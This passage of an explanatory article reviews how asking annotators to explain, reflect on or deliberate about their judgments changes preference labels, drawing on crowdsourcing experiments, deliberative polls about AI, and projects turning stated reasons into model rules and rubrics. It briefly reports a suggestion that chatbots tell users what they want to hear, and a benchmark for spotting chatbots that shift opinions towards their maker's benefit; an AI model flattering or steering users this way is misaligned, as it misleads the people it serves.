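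The same could easily happen with chatbot answers. Two annotators might both write "it's very blunt" about the candid café answer and make opposite choices, because only one of them likes bluntness. A developer would need both the label and the reason to understand either choice. *LiTEx* (2025) points out that people can highlight the same words for different reasons, so highlights are a poor substitute for written reasons.

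Explanations also exposed a few mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found six responses, out of more than 1,400, in which the explanation showed that the annotator had misread a sentence, and all six labels differed from everyone else's. The researchers also had people relabel 12 pairs on which five earlier annotators had been unanimous, and this time the labels varied. The explanations may not have caused the variation, because the annotators were also new and could choose more than one label.

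In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to identify which of four annotators had written an explanation and its label. It was right about 57% of the time from a single example and 96% of the time from the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. People evidently have stable habits in how they label and explain. A model trained on thousands of explanations from a few annotators could pick up those habits along with their judgments.

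### When agreement measures quality

If a question has a right answer and people make their mistakes independently, agreement is a good sign. Two workers who are each right with probability p on a yes-or-no question agree with probability

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

Two annotators who choose independently between two labels agree 54.5% of the time if each is right 65% of the time, 68% if each is right 80%, and 90.5% if each is right 95%. So when Kutlu's workers began to agree more, they had probably become more accurate, and the expert judgments confirmed it.

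Where people's values differ, p is the share who hold one of the two views. If 60% of the public prefers the candid café answer, two randomly chosen people who both judge carefully will agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for two people clicking at random. The agreement rate therefore barely distinguishes a thoughtful but divided public from one that isn't reading the answers. If requiring reasons then raised agreement to 70%, the annotators might have found a consideration that persuaded most of them, but they might also have chosen whichever answer was easier to defend, or annotators in the minority might have quit.

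Asking the same people again would help tell these apart, because careful annotators should mostly repeat their choices, unlike people who click at random. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* cites consumer research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable. But Kutlu's experiment measured only agreement between different workers, so it can't show whether requiring an excerpt made individual workers more consistent.

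Developers who use language models as judges may not notice when people disagree. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), these judges pick a winner about as often when people's preferences diverge as when people agree. The judges generally choose the response the majority prefers instead of calling a tie.

### Talking about experience before labelling

An experiment on hate speech had the opposite effect on agreement to Kutlu's. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested whether people judge ambiguous posts differently after thinking about their own lives. They used 30 artificial posts about immigration, religion, and gender and sexuality, none of which contained slurs or threats. Each was meant to look like ordinary commentary to most readers but to mean something different to people from the group it was about.

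The researchers compared 60 people who went through a preparation called AXLE with 44 who didn't. The preparation began with a neutral short story about a local dispute, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants. A chatbot then asked up to five questions about the person's connection to the subject. The chatbot was designed to draw out seven aspects of their background, including class, language and religion-related or regional culture, without listing them. A language model then turned the conversation into a first-person account of at least 120 words, which the person could consult while working.

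Everyone then labelled ten posts, producing 1,040 labels. They rated how harmful each post was from 1 to 5, said how relevant their own identity or experience felt, and wrote a rationale of at least 50 words. Because both groups had to write rationales, the experiment tests the effect of reflecting beforehand but can't show the effect of having to explain.

| | Without the preparation | With the preparation |
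|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating, 1 to 5 | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Posts rated "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Posts rated "not harmful" | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| Entropy of the harm ratings, in bits | 1.88 | 2.05 |
| Agreement (alpha) | 0.111 | 0.066 |

Entropy measures how spread out the ratings are. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of people giving each rating, entropy equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero when everyone gives the same rating and 2.32 when all five are equally common. The change from 1.88 to 2.05 is like going from ratings spread evenly over 3.7 categories to 4.1.

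The reasons people gave changed much more than their ratings did. In a sample of 240 rationales, the share that drew on personal experience, group membership or familiarity with a way of talking rose from 21% to 51%, while the share that relied only on the literal wording fell from 41% to 12.5%. About two-thirds of the rationales in each group committed to a single interpretation, so people hadn't become more hesitant. A model trained only on the ratings would therefore learn a modest shift, while one trained on the rationales would learn a very different account of what makes a post harmful.

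The effect on harm ratings was somewhat larger among people the researchers had not recruited for relevant experience (0.40 points) than among those they had (0.28). Recruiting people with that experience did not by itself change the ratings significantly. Munir and colleagues conclude that experience affects labels only when something brings it to mind. If they're right, hiring migrants isn't enough to make a dataset reflect migrants' experience.

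### Were they telling the researchers what they wanted to hear?

People who have just discussed prejudice with a chatbot may guess that the researchers are interested in harm and rate posts more harshly to be helpful, which psychologists call a demand effect. Munir and colleagues say that a demand effect could have caused the higher average, but they think the wider spread of ratings counts against it. They argue that if everyone had been trying to please the researchers, the ratings should have moved closer together.

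This argument is weaker than it looks, because demand could easily spread ratings out if only some people responded to it. On posts about religion, the average harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread stayed about the same, which is what the researchers say a demand effect should look like. On posts about gender, the spread widened the most, from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, but the average hardly moved, which is harder to explain as an attempt to please anyone. People seem to have engaged more with those posts and then moved in opposite directions. Each comparison rests on only a few posts, so neither pattern is certain.

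Some annotators also used their own background to justify a lower rating, arguing that a post was harmless because they had never come across the hostile meaning others might see in it. This suggests that reflection gave people new reasons for their views but didn't always shift those views in the same direction.

Even so, the preparation combined a story, a conversation and a written account, and any of these could have produced the effect. Because a language model wrote the account, the model's version of annotators' lives may have influenced them. Munir and colleagues warn that someone could use such preparation to manufacture the labels they wanted. The researchers chose posts that people were likely to interpret differently, so the effect on ordinary posts would probably be smaller.

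Other prompts could push labels in a different direction. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) cites a 2019 study in which making annotators aware of their racial bias reduced it, presumably because they wrongly flagged fewer posts. A developer's choice of what annotators should reflect on can therefore influence the values the model learns.

### Second thoughts after a rating

Annotators can also reflect too late to change their labels. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 online workers to rate the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for luxury skincare. Afterwards, in what the researchers call reflexive annotating, the workers reread each advertisement, highlighted passages, tagged them with parts of their own identity and explained the connection.

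One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair". While reflecting, she noticed that it asked for native English speakers, which could exclude bilingual people with perfect fluency. A dataset that kept both her rating and her reflection would pair the label "very fair" with an explanation of why the text might be unfair. A form that let her revise the rating would have captured the change. But the study had no comparison group, so she might have noticed this just by rereading the advertisement.

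The explanations weren't always clear, either. One worker highlighted "exclusive" in the skincare text and wrote only that the text used the word, not whether that was good or bad. Another said in an interview that she hadn't written that she thought a passage was good because that seemed obvious to her. A person might guess what she meant, but a model trained on her explanation could learn the opposite.

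This kind of reflection takes time and can be emotionally demanding. The workers spent an average of 32 minutes on the whole task, which had only two texts to judge. One man said that recalling his childhood was emotional, and a woman described feeling guilty about the advantages of being white. Some workers wrote very little, and one explanation was the single word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues think these workers chose not to put more effort into the task. If the people most affected by a subject also find it the most painful to discuss, compulsory reflection could lose the perspectives it was meant to collect.

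### The missing experiment on chatbot answers

Four searches of a large archive of research papers found no experiment that randomly assigned people to explain or not explain their preferences between AI answers, though one may exist elsewhere. The obvious candidates don't provide this test. *Peering Through Preferences* collected explanations for 50 pairs of answers to study how people judge them. The explanations were longer and more detailed when people ranked two answers than when they rated each one separately, but the researchers analyzed them qualitatively, not to test whether explaining changed anyone's verdict. In the Community Alignment dataset, only some of the comparisons include reasons, and comparing those with the rest would be misleading unless the ones with reasons were determined by chance.

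If requiring reasons reduced support for candid answers from 55% to 45%, an experiment with about 390 judgments in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a two-point change, like the one in Ng's moral dilemmas, would take about 9,700 in each group. With 3,500 in each group, the number Kutlu's team collected for each version of its task, researchers could expect to detect a change of a little over three points. They would need more judgments if each person judged many pairs, because one person's judgments tend to be similar. They would also have to assign people to groups before describing the job and track who dropped out. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether requiring reasons changed annotators' judgments or only changed who took part.

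## What changes when people exchange reasons

The workers who copied out excerpts for Kutlu's team worked alone. If Mercier and Sperber are right that people judge their own arguments leniently, workers should improve more when someone who disagrees can reply. Several research teams have tested this with paid workers.

### Arguing about where people have lived

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) showed Mechanical Turk workers a sentence and asked whether it established that a person had lived in a particular place. Under the official rules, working in a city doesn't count as having lived there, but holding national office counts as having lived in the country.

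In the MicroTalk workflow, a worker answers a question, writes a justification, reads an earlier worker's argument for the opposite answer, and then keeps or changes the answer. To save money, workers in the full version write a justification only if none is on file for their answer.

In a test of the basic steps, 51 workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, while 116 who also justified and reconsidered every answer were right 71% of the time. The second group was already right 66% of the time on first answers, before reading any counterargument to those answers. Drapeau and colleagues think having to justify answers caused some of the improvement. If so, this is one of the few direct signs that requiring reasons changes labels. But these workers had also read counterarguments on earlier questions, mostly written by accurate workers, and may have learned the rules from those.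 The researchers also couldn't rule out that the two groups differed in who took part.

Another weakness of the test is that the correct answer was "true" for all 20 of the difficult sentences the researchers chose. Anything that made workers more likely to answer "true" would have looked like an improvement in accuracy.

Even so, arguments raised accuracy when extra labels couldn't. A majority vote without arguments stayed at about 58% accuracy because most workers shared the same misunderstanding. For the same money, the full workflow reached 84%, though only with workers selected for writing the most complex justifications.

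The researchers made that selection because, in an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument as switched to one after reading a sound argument. In a later test, workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one the researchers had written. There was no detectable difference in how often those changes led to the right answer. A developer who showed annotators well-written arguments about candour would see many labels change and have no answer key to check whether the new labels were better.

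The selection method would be hard to defend for questions of value, because it used a readability formula that gives higher scores to longer words and sentences. A developer who applied it to the public's opinions would favour people who write elaborately.

### Answering back

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the stored counterargument with a live chat between two workers who had given different answers. Workers first had to pass a test on the rules and practise recognising good justifications. Either worker could end a chat at any time.

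Accuracy on the question of where people had lived rose by 16.7 percentage points after these discussions, compared with 6.8 points in the team's own version of MicroTalk. The discussions took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, while reading a counterargument and reconsidering took 14 seconds.

Cicero's most striking result came from a word game, in which workers' accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion. Workers had to find a word related to a positive clue but to none of the negative ones. In a training example, the positive clues were "suit" and "tie", the negative clues were "corporation" and "speed", and the candidates were "business", "card" and "knot". The answer is "card", because businesses are corporations and a knot is a unit of speed. The real questions had about seven to ten candidates.

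With only 12 workers and seven questions, the improvement was from 56 to 83 correct answers out of 84. There was no comparison group. Workers had an average of six discussions each, and someone whose partners kept giving the same answer might have switched without following the argument. But the transcripts suggest that arguments mattered. The researchers attributed 55% of the changed answers to a convincing argument, 28% to agreement about what something in the question meant, and 17% to a better understanding of the task.

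The arguments were easier to settle because expert testers had confirmed that every question had one best answer. For example, pointing out that a knot is a unit of speed leaves little to discuss. But two annotators could agree on every fact about the café and still disagree about how blunt to be with its owner.

Kutlu and colleagues tried a cheaper, one-way exchange. One worker labelled a web page and copied out an excerpt as evidence. Four reviewers then saw the label and the excerpt, confirmed or changed the label, and explained why. Agreement among the reviewers reached a kappa of 0.85, compared with 0.79 among workers who had each found their own excerpt.

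That agreement arose partly because all four reviewers saw the same label before they judged. If they had only copied it, they would have agreed perfectly and repeated all of the first worker's mistakes. But they did more than copy, since a first worker and one reviewer were right 85% of the time, compared with 80% for a single worker who provided an excerpt. With contested chatbot answers, developers would have only the agreement figure, so they couldn't tell careful reviewers from ones who copied the first annotator.

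### When discussion doesn't settle it

People who discuss a question also get a second look at it and learn that somebody disagrees. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) separated these effects in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. Some workers only reconsidered their answers, others first learned how their group had voted, and the rest discussed the question as well. Only discussion produced a detectable improvement on the question of where people had lived. But the two groups without discussion had only 24 and 26 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from a second look.

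The study also had workers judge whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, a task closer to judging the tone of a chatbot's answer. The researchers picked reviews on which five earlier annotators had split three to two. They put workers in groups of three with one dissenter, had them discuss each case in writing over two rounds, and then asked each person privately for a final answer. Workers could also call a case "irresolvable".

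In both tasks, the reasons people gave for disagreeing helped predict whether they would reach agreement. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of agreement were about a ninth as high when everyone in a group thought the answer depended on personal taste as when nobody did. Disputes were also harder to settle when people blamed a vague definition or contradictory evidence. Developers could use this to sort borderline cases. If a disagreement ends once someone points out a missed sentence, they can correct the label. If it continues after two rounds of discussion, they should probably record the split instead of pressing for a single answer.

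The dissenter may just give in. Groups that began with a two-to-one split ended up unanimous for the majority about half the time, which Schaekermann and colleagues take as evidence that their method discourages groupthink. But the other half includes groups that never agreed, so the majority may still have won over the dissenter much more often than the reverse. The researchers had also offered everyone an extra 50 cents if the whole group ended up with the correct answer, so a dissenter who held out could cost the others money.

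### How a deliberative poll works

Discussions about public policy can't be checked against a set of correct answers. In the 1980s, the political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what a representative group of citizens would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it carefully. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll on how chatbots should behave, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook.

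A deliberative poll starts with an ordinary survey of a sample of the public. For the Meta forum, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 4,000 people in each of Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and asked whether they wanted to join online discussions. Most of those who said yes received an invitation, and the rest of them formed a control group that only answered surveys.

The 1,545 participants received briefing materials, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals. Over a weekend in October 2023, they discussed the proposals in small video groups, where software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and intervened if anyone was rude. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, then heard the answers in a session with the other groups. Discussions and expert sessions alternated. Afterwards,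 participants answered the survey again.

Participants fill in the final survey individually, so a group doesn't have to reach a verdict, unlike a jury or an annotation project that asks a group to agree on one label.

The best-known American example, America in One Room, brought together 526 registered voters in 2019 to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. The organisers recruited them from a random sample of addresses. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) analysed five questions about the opposing party's supporters, such as whether they were thinking clearly. Hostility fell by an average of 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a small but statistically significant change. It fell by 0.37 among Republicans, 0.26 among independents and only 0.07 among Democrats.

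Democrats and Republicans also moved closer together on policy. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) looked at 65 proposals from four American polls, including the American part of the 2023 chatbot forum, and found that the gap between the two groups narrowed by 0.31 points on average.

### What people decided about AI

A forum in November 2025 shows in more detail which opinions change. It asked 319 Americans about glasses with a built-in AI system that can record the wearer's surroundings. The table uses figures from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), except for the last column, which shows support recalculated without people who had no opinion or didn't answer.

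| Proposal | Support | No opinion or no answer | Support among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wearer controls when the glasses process and record | 72.5% → 85.5% | 10.0% → 1.9% | 81% → 87% |
| The glasses always process and decide for themselves when to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 13.3% → 3.9% | 21% → 17% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 62.7% → 80.4% | 6.7% → 1.7% | 67% → 82% |
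| People decide for themselves in public places | 59.2% → 67.9% | 10.7% → 1.7% | 66% → 69% |
| Governments decide in public places | 31.6% → 38.9% | 10.6% → 3.2% | 35% → 40% |
| There are no rules in public places | 35.8% → 24.3% | 8.3% → 0.4% | 39% → 24% |

Some of these changes come mostly from people forming an opinion. Support for letting people decide for themselves in public rose by almost nine points, but by only about three among those with an opinion, and the change in the average score wasn't statistically significant. Other views did shift, including support for letting workplaces and schools set the rules, which rose by about 15 points even after the adjustment. Participants worried about students cheating and about privacy and data security at work.

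The people who stopped saying "don't know" may have worked out what they thought. Or, after hours of discussion at the forum, they may have felt that they ought to have a view, in which case their answers look like preferences but are still non-attitudes.

None of the six proposals switched between net support and net opposition. The existing lean usually got stronger, which would still affect a reward model. If a developer treated support for workplace and school rules as votes for an answer and opposition as votes against it, the fitted gap would double, from ln(62.7/20.6), about 1.11, to ln(80.4/8.5), about 2.25.

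These before-and-after differences don't subtract any change in the control group, so part of each difference could come from the news or from answering the same questions twice.

Another forum that month asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences rather than guess from their location or language. Neither summary gives percentages, so we can't tell from them how much the discussion changed participants'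 views.

People also tended to leave these events feeling better about AI. In all ten national groups at Meta's 2023, 2024 and 2025 forums, the share who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives went up. The increases ranged from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. Perhaps the participants learned that AI was more useful than they had thought. But Meta sells AI products and helped organise the events, so a forum run by a consumer group might not have had the same effect.

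### Taking the ingredients apart

A deliberative poll exposes people to so many influences that its results can't show which one changed their minds. Participants also learn things outside the discussions. In the 2023 forum, the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys. Some may have changed their minds about chatbots because they tried one.

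Other experiments leave some of these influences out:

| What people did | New facts | Other people's positions | Other people's reasons | Giving their own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw how their group had voted (Schaekermann) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Saw how Reddit users had voted | No | Yes | No | Optional, afterwards |
| Read a counterargument (MicroTalk) | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
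| Discussed a policy with a chatbot | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Took part in a deliberative poll | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Reddit experiment is the cleanest test of social pressure. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 135 dilemmas from a forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the writer hadn't told a partner about being a millionaire. The 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas and said how confident they were. Some then saw what percentage of Reddit users agreed and disagreed with them, but none of the users' arguments. A control group picked topics for each dilemma without learning what anyone else thought. Everyone then judged the same dilemma again.

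Among people who saw the percentages, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person switched sides or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in the control group. Where people had room to become more confident, 25.9% did so after seeing the percentages, compared with 8.6% of the control group. So an annotation form that displays a running vote could lead annotators to change "slightly better" to "much better" without giving them a new reason.

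Some people saw how many people were on each side and how certain they were. Among them, those in the minority weakened their position less often when their own side was at least as certain as the majority. Seeing this might help an annotator who has noticed something everyone else missed to keep their view, but it would equally help one who is certain but wrong.

This seems to conflict with Schaekermann's result, where workers did not improve after learning how their group had voted. But people can change their answers without becoming more accurate on average, especially if some move towards the right answer and others away from it. A group of three is also easier to ignore than a crowd on Reddit.

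Pressure from a majority could change what a model learns even if the reasons people exchange are worthless. Suppose that 55% of annotators prefer the candid café answer, and a developer puts them into random groups of three. If each group adopts its majority's view, 57.5% of annotators will choose the candid answer. In groups of eleven, 63% will. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, the odds of the trained model giving the candid answer would rise from 7.4 to 1 to about 20 to 1 with groups of three, and to about 230 to 1 with groups of eleven. Collecting each person's label privately after the discussion, as deliberative polls do with survey answers, should reduce this effect, but people may still remember which side most of the group was on.

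Hewitt and colleagues tested the effect of information without a group by having 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed proposals from the four deliberative polls, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average and tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had, while the travel conversations showed no such pattern. So a private conversation with a well-informed partner may be enough to produce some of the shift seen in a deliberative poll.

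The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed after the chatbot conversations, though. It grew by 0.03 points, whereas it had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than a political opponent would. If so, annotators who reflect with a chatbot might become better informed without having their assumptions challenged. But the polls and the chatbot experiment involved different people, in different years, for very different lengths of time, so something other than a lack of disagreement may explain the different results.

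Wali and Tayyab tested the briefing alone, using AI models playing America in One Room participants instead of real people. On questions about the other party, GPT-5.1's characters became 0.50 points more hostile after reading the briefing. Characters played by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B became less hostile by between 1.04 and 1.42 points, five to seven times the change in real people. DeepSeek V3's characters barely changed.

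Wali and Tayyab treat the human shift as a response to the same information, but the real participants had also deliberated together. The comparison therefore doesn't show what a briefing alone does to people, though it suggests that developers shouldn't replace a public forum with simulated citizens. When the researchers replaced the policy briefing with articles about topics like pasta and chess, the characters played by GPT-5.1 and those played by Gemini both became 0.75 points less hostile to the other party.

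The effect of having to give reasons is the hardest to isolate. MicroTalk's rise from 59% to 66% on first answers comes closest to measuring it, but those workers were also reading other people's arguments. A better experiment would show everyone the same arguments and require a randomly chosen group to write their own.

### Is a deliberated opinion a better one?

Hewitt and colleagues base their case for deliberation on the process, without claiming that it always leads people to the right answer. People who disagree about taxes may still agree that hearing both sides and questioning experts is a fair way to form a view. Participants learn about the subject, and if they change their minds, they mostly do so because of reasons they accept. In the terms used earlier, their opinions should be more defensible, whether or not they are more consistent.

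DeliberationBench applies this idea to AI by using the opinion changes in deliberative polls as a standard for judging whether a chatbot influences people in a healthy way. Moving users in the same direction as the polls counts in a chatbot's favour, while moving them in the opposite direction calls for investigation, particularly if the change would benefit the chatbot's maker. Hewitt and colleagues don't recommend training models to match the polls, because a chatbot could reach the same result by worse means, or could move someone the other way by telling them something true that the poll had left out.

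The standard also depends on whoever writes the briefing. Hewitt and colleagues accept that every selection of facts has some bias, and that the method comes from Western liberal democracies. Advisory committees and competing experts reduce the problem, and anyone can inspect a published briefing more easily than what an annotator had in mind.

In the polls behind DeliberationBench, people's opinions grew closer together after discussion, and the gap between the parties narrowed. Chang and colleagues report that users and non-users of chatbots also generally moved towards each other in the 2023 forum. This may not hold for every subject. Hewitt and colleagues limit the claim to complicated policy questions, as opposed to symbolic issues tied to people's identities. How an AI model should discuss abortion might be one of those symbolic issues.

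Confident speakers could also dominate the discussion. Stanford's software shares out speaking time, which helps, but it can't make people equally persuasive. Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups were less likely to agree when their members wrote similar amounts, and less likely to be right when they did agree. It makes sense for one person to do most of the explaining if they have spotted the decisive fact. But on questions of value, the most talkative person has no special claim to be right.

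Self-selection is a more serious problem. For the 2023 forum, only about a third of the people surveyed were interested in taking part, and only 39% of those invited attended, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. Even if the two groups were alike at first, the people who attended for a weekend may have been more curious or more open to persuasion than those who answered a questionnaire. Weighting the results by age, gender and education doesn't correct for such differences. Around 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, which suggests that the forum attracted people interested in AI.

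The organisers can compare the two groups' first answers to check whether they started with similar opinions, but they can't check whether the groups were equally likely to change their minds. Paid annotators also choose their jobs, and companies seldom publish how many people turned the work down, so a forum with known gaps may still represent the public better than a few dozen contractors.

Finally, the effects may fade. Stanford's lab hopes that informed opinion can give companies "durable steers", but a survey taken after the event can't show how long the new views last. In the research by Simon and colleagues described earlier, preferences that shifted during a decision returned to their starting point within a week. Surveying participants again months later would test whether the changes from deliberation last longer.

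If the effects did fade, the view people reached through deliberation could still be right. Someone may drift back to their old opinion about recording strangers because they have forgotten the arguments, without having found any fault in the new one. The view people held when they knew most about the subject seems the better guide to the public's considered judgment. Fading matters more to a developer who wants a model that people will be comfortable with next year.

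### From survey answers to training

Meta describes its forum on AI agents as a source of "considered feedback" on product and policy decisions. In their accounts of the forum, neither Meta nor Stanford describes training a model on the results. The public can also contribute written principles. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered 1,000 people to draft a constitution for AI.

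Survey answers would be hard to train on directly. One proposal in the 2023 forum was that chatbots should be "predictable and inoffensive by default". To apply this to the café example, someone would have to decide whether it is offensive to tell people that their business will probably fail. That decision could matter more than anything the participants said.

Developers could avoid this step by asking participants to compare pairs of chatbot answers before and after the forum. If 1,545 people judged 20 pairs each time, they would produce about 31,000 labels before the discussion and the same number after it. Training a reward model on each set, and doing the same with a control group, would show whether deliberation had changed the values the models learned.

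## Projects that turn stated reasons into criteria for models

Some projects start from particular questions and answers, whereas the forums run with Meta asked people about broad proposals. These projects ask people what matters in each case and turn the replies into rules or scoring criteria that a developer can apply to answers nobody has judged yet.

### From rankings to a rulebook

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI had already been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people when it wrote *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to incorporate public opinion into the Model Spec itself.

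About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 invented requests on subjects where reasonable people differ. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices, in their native language if they liked. They also scored some prepared criteria and wrote their own. They did not have to read the Model Spec.

To find out where participants disagreed with the Model Spec, the researchers had a language model rank the same answers by following it. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

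The 80% figure may make the Model Spec look better than it is. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had earlier been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Where the Model Spec was vague, the model may have relied on what it had already learned about people's preferences.

The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the automated version, a model read the rankings and explanations, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. A model then checked whether the participants' explanations supported, contradicted or didn't address each change.

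In the automated version, explanations could suggest a change, but the change was kept only if it improved the match with the rankings, however good the argument for it. In the researcher's version, explanations could also count against a change. The researcher also caught things the automated version missed, such as that participants would want a model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation.

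An explanation of one ranking is weak evidence for a general rule. Someone who prefers the candid café answer because "he needs to hear it before he spends the money" hasn't said whether a model should be equally frank about a first novel. OpenAI acknowledges that settling this would require going back to people and asking about the proposed rule, which it didn't do with the final proposals.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and adopted a clarification on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old wording allowed "general" persuasive content, and the new wording allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of party or politician. OpenAI kept the ban on exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. It rejected a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular people, although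 many participants favoured it. It deferred a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults because it wanted to do more research and product work first. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of all three decisions.

OpenAI's objection to the rejected change concerned something participants had little chance to consider. A person ranking four answers might reasonably like a campaign message written for people like them, but the danger comes when somebody sends out millions of such messages, each adjusted to its reader. OpenAI concedes that the study collected preferences about individual answers and may not have captured these wider effects. A version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) published two months later rules out targeted or scaled manipulation.

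OpenAI may well have been right to overrule the participants. But if they had discussed the risk, as people do in a deliberative poll, some might have changed their minds, and OpenAI would have learned whether the public agreed with its objection. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI took evidence from the participants but kept the authority. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, so participants had the least influence over the rules that override the others.

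### Turning reasons into a score

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the criteria from the same study to build a rubric for each request. The rubrics make people's reasons much easier to inspect. For example, if a crowd prefers one answer to a question about universal basic income, a developer can check whether people wanted evidence from real trials, arguments on both sides or a clear verdict.

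For each request, participants ranked the four answers before they saw any criteria. They then rated six prepared criteria from −10 to +10. A positive rating means the model should do what the criterion describes, a negative rating means it should avoid it, and the size of the rating shows how much the participant cares. Participants could also add and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these additions, so each has only one rating.

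Because the ranking came first and there was no group without criteria, the study can't show whether thinking about criteria changes which answer people prefer. Randomly showing half the participants the criteria before the answers would test part of this.

Hitzig and colleagues used language models to clean up what participants wrote, removing comments such as "I like this", contradictions such as "be neutral and take a position on one side", and anything unclear or irrelevant. This left 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria, or about fifteen per request. If everyone who judged a request saw the same six prepared criteria, about nine of those fifteen came from participants.

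The full rubric keeps all of them, including ones that conflict. An answer's score depends on which criteria it meets:

contribution of a criterion = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

score = total contribution of the criteria the answer meets / highest achievable total

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the weight added by each additional rater shrinks quickly. A criterion rated by 16 people gets twice the weight of one rated by a single person, and a criterion rated by 10,000 people gets ten times the weight.

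Suppose 16 people rate the criterion "says plainly how risky the café is" and give it an average of +6. Only one participant rates "suggests talking to an accountant", which they wrote themselves, and they give it +8. After weighting for the number of raters, the first criterion contributes 6 × 2 = 12 and the second 8 × 1 = 8. The candid answer scores 12/20, or 0.6, because it meets only the first criterion, and the cautious answer scores 0.4 because it meets only the second. Without the weighting, the cautious answer would have won 8 to 6. If every rater had counted in full, the candid answer would have won 96 to 8.

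An answer loses points when it meets a criterion describing behavior that people want the model to avoid. If 16 people rate "belittles the user" at −5 on average, a candid answer that belittles the user loses 10 points and drops to 2/20.

The rule can still let one person outweigh a majority. Suppose that 12 of the 16 rate plain speaking +6 and the other 4 rate it −6. The average falls to 3, so the criterion contributes only 6, and the accountant wins with 8. A criterion that only its author has rated has no opposing ratings to lower its average. People presumably also tend to write down things they feel strongly about, which would push these solitary ratings up. On the other hand, a criterion that everyone else would have rated +9 gets half the weight it would have had with 16 raters if only its author rates it.

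### Do the criteria predict what people prefer?

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the requests. Of the 982 participants, 685 had been in the original study and returned to requests they had seen before. The other 297 were new and came from 31 countries. For each request, participants ranked three answers: the crowd's original favourite, a version that a language model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version it had rewritten only to be more helpful and clear.

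Participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. That isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing, but no single score can predict individual choices very well when people disagree. If 65% of people prefer one answer, a score that ranks that answer higher will still be wrong about the other 35% of choices.

Comparing the scores with the crowd's combined ranking avoids this problem. The full rubric put pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd 75% of the time, and a shorter version did so 76% of the time. People preferred the higher-scoring answer more reliably when the difference between the two scores was larger, and small differences did little to predict which answer they preferred.

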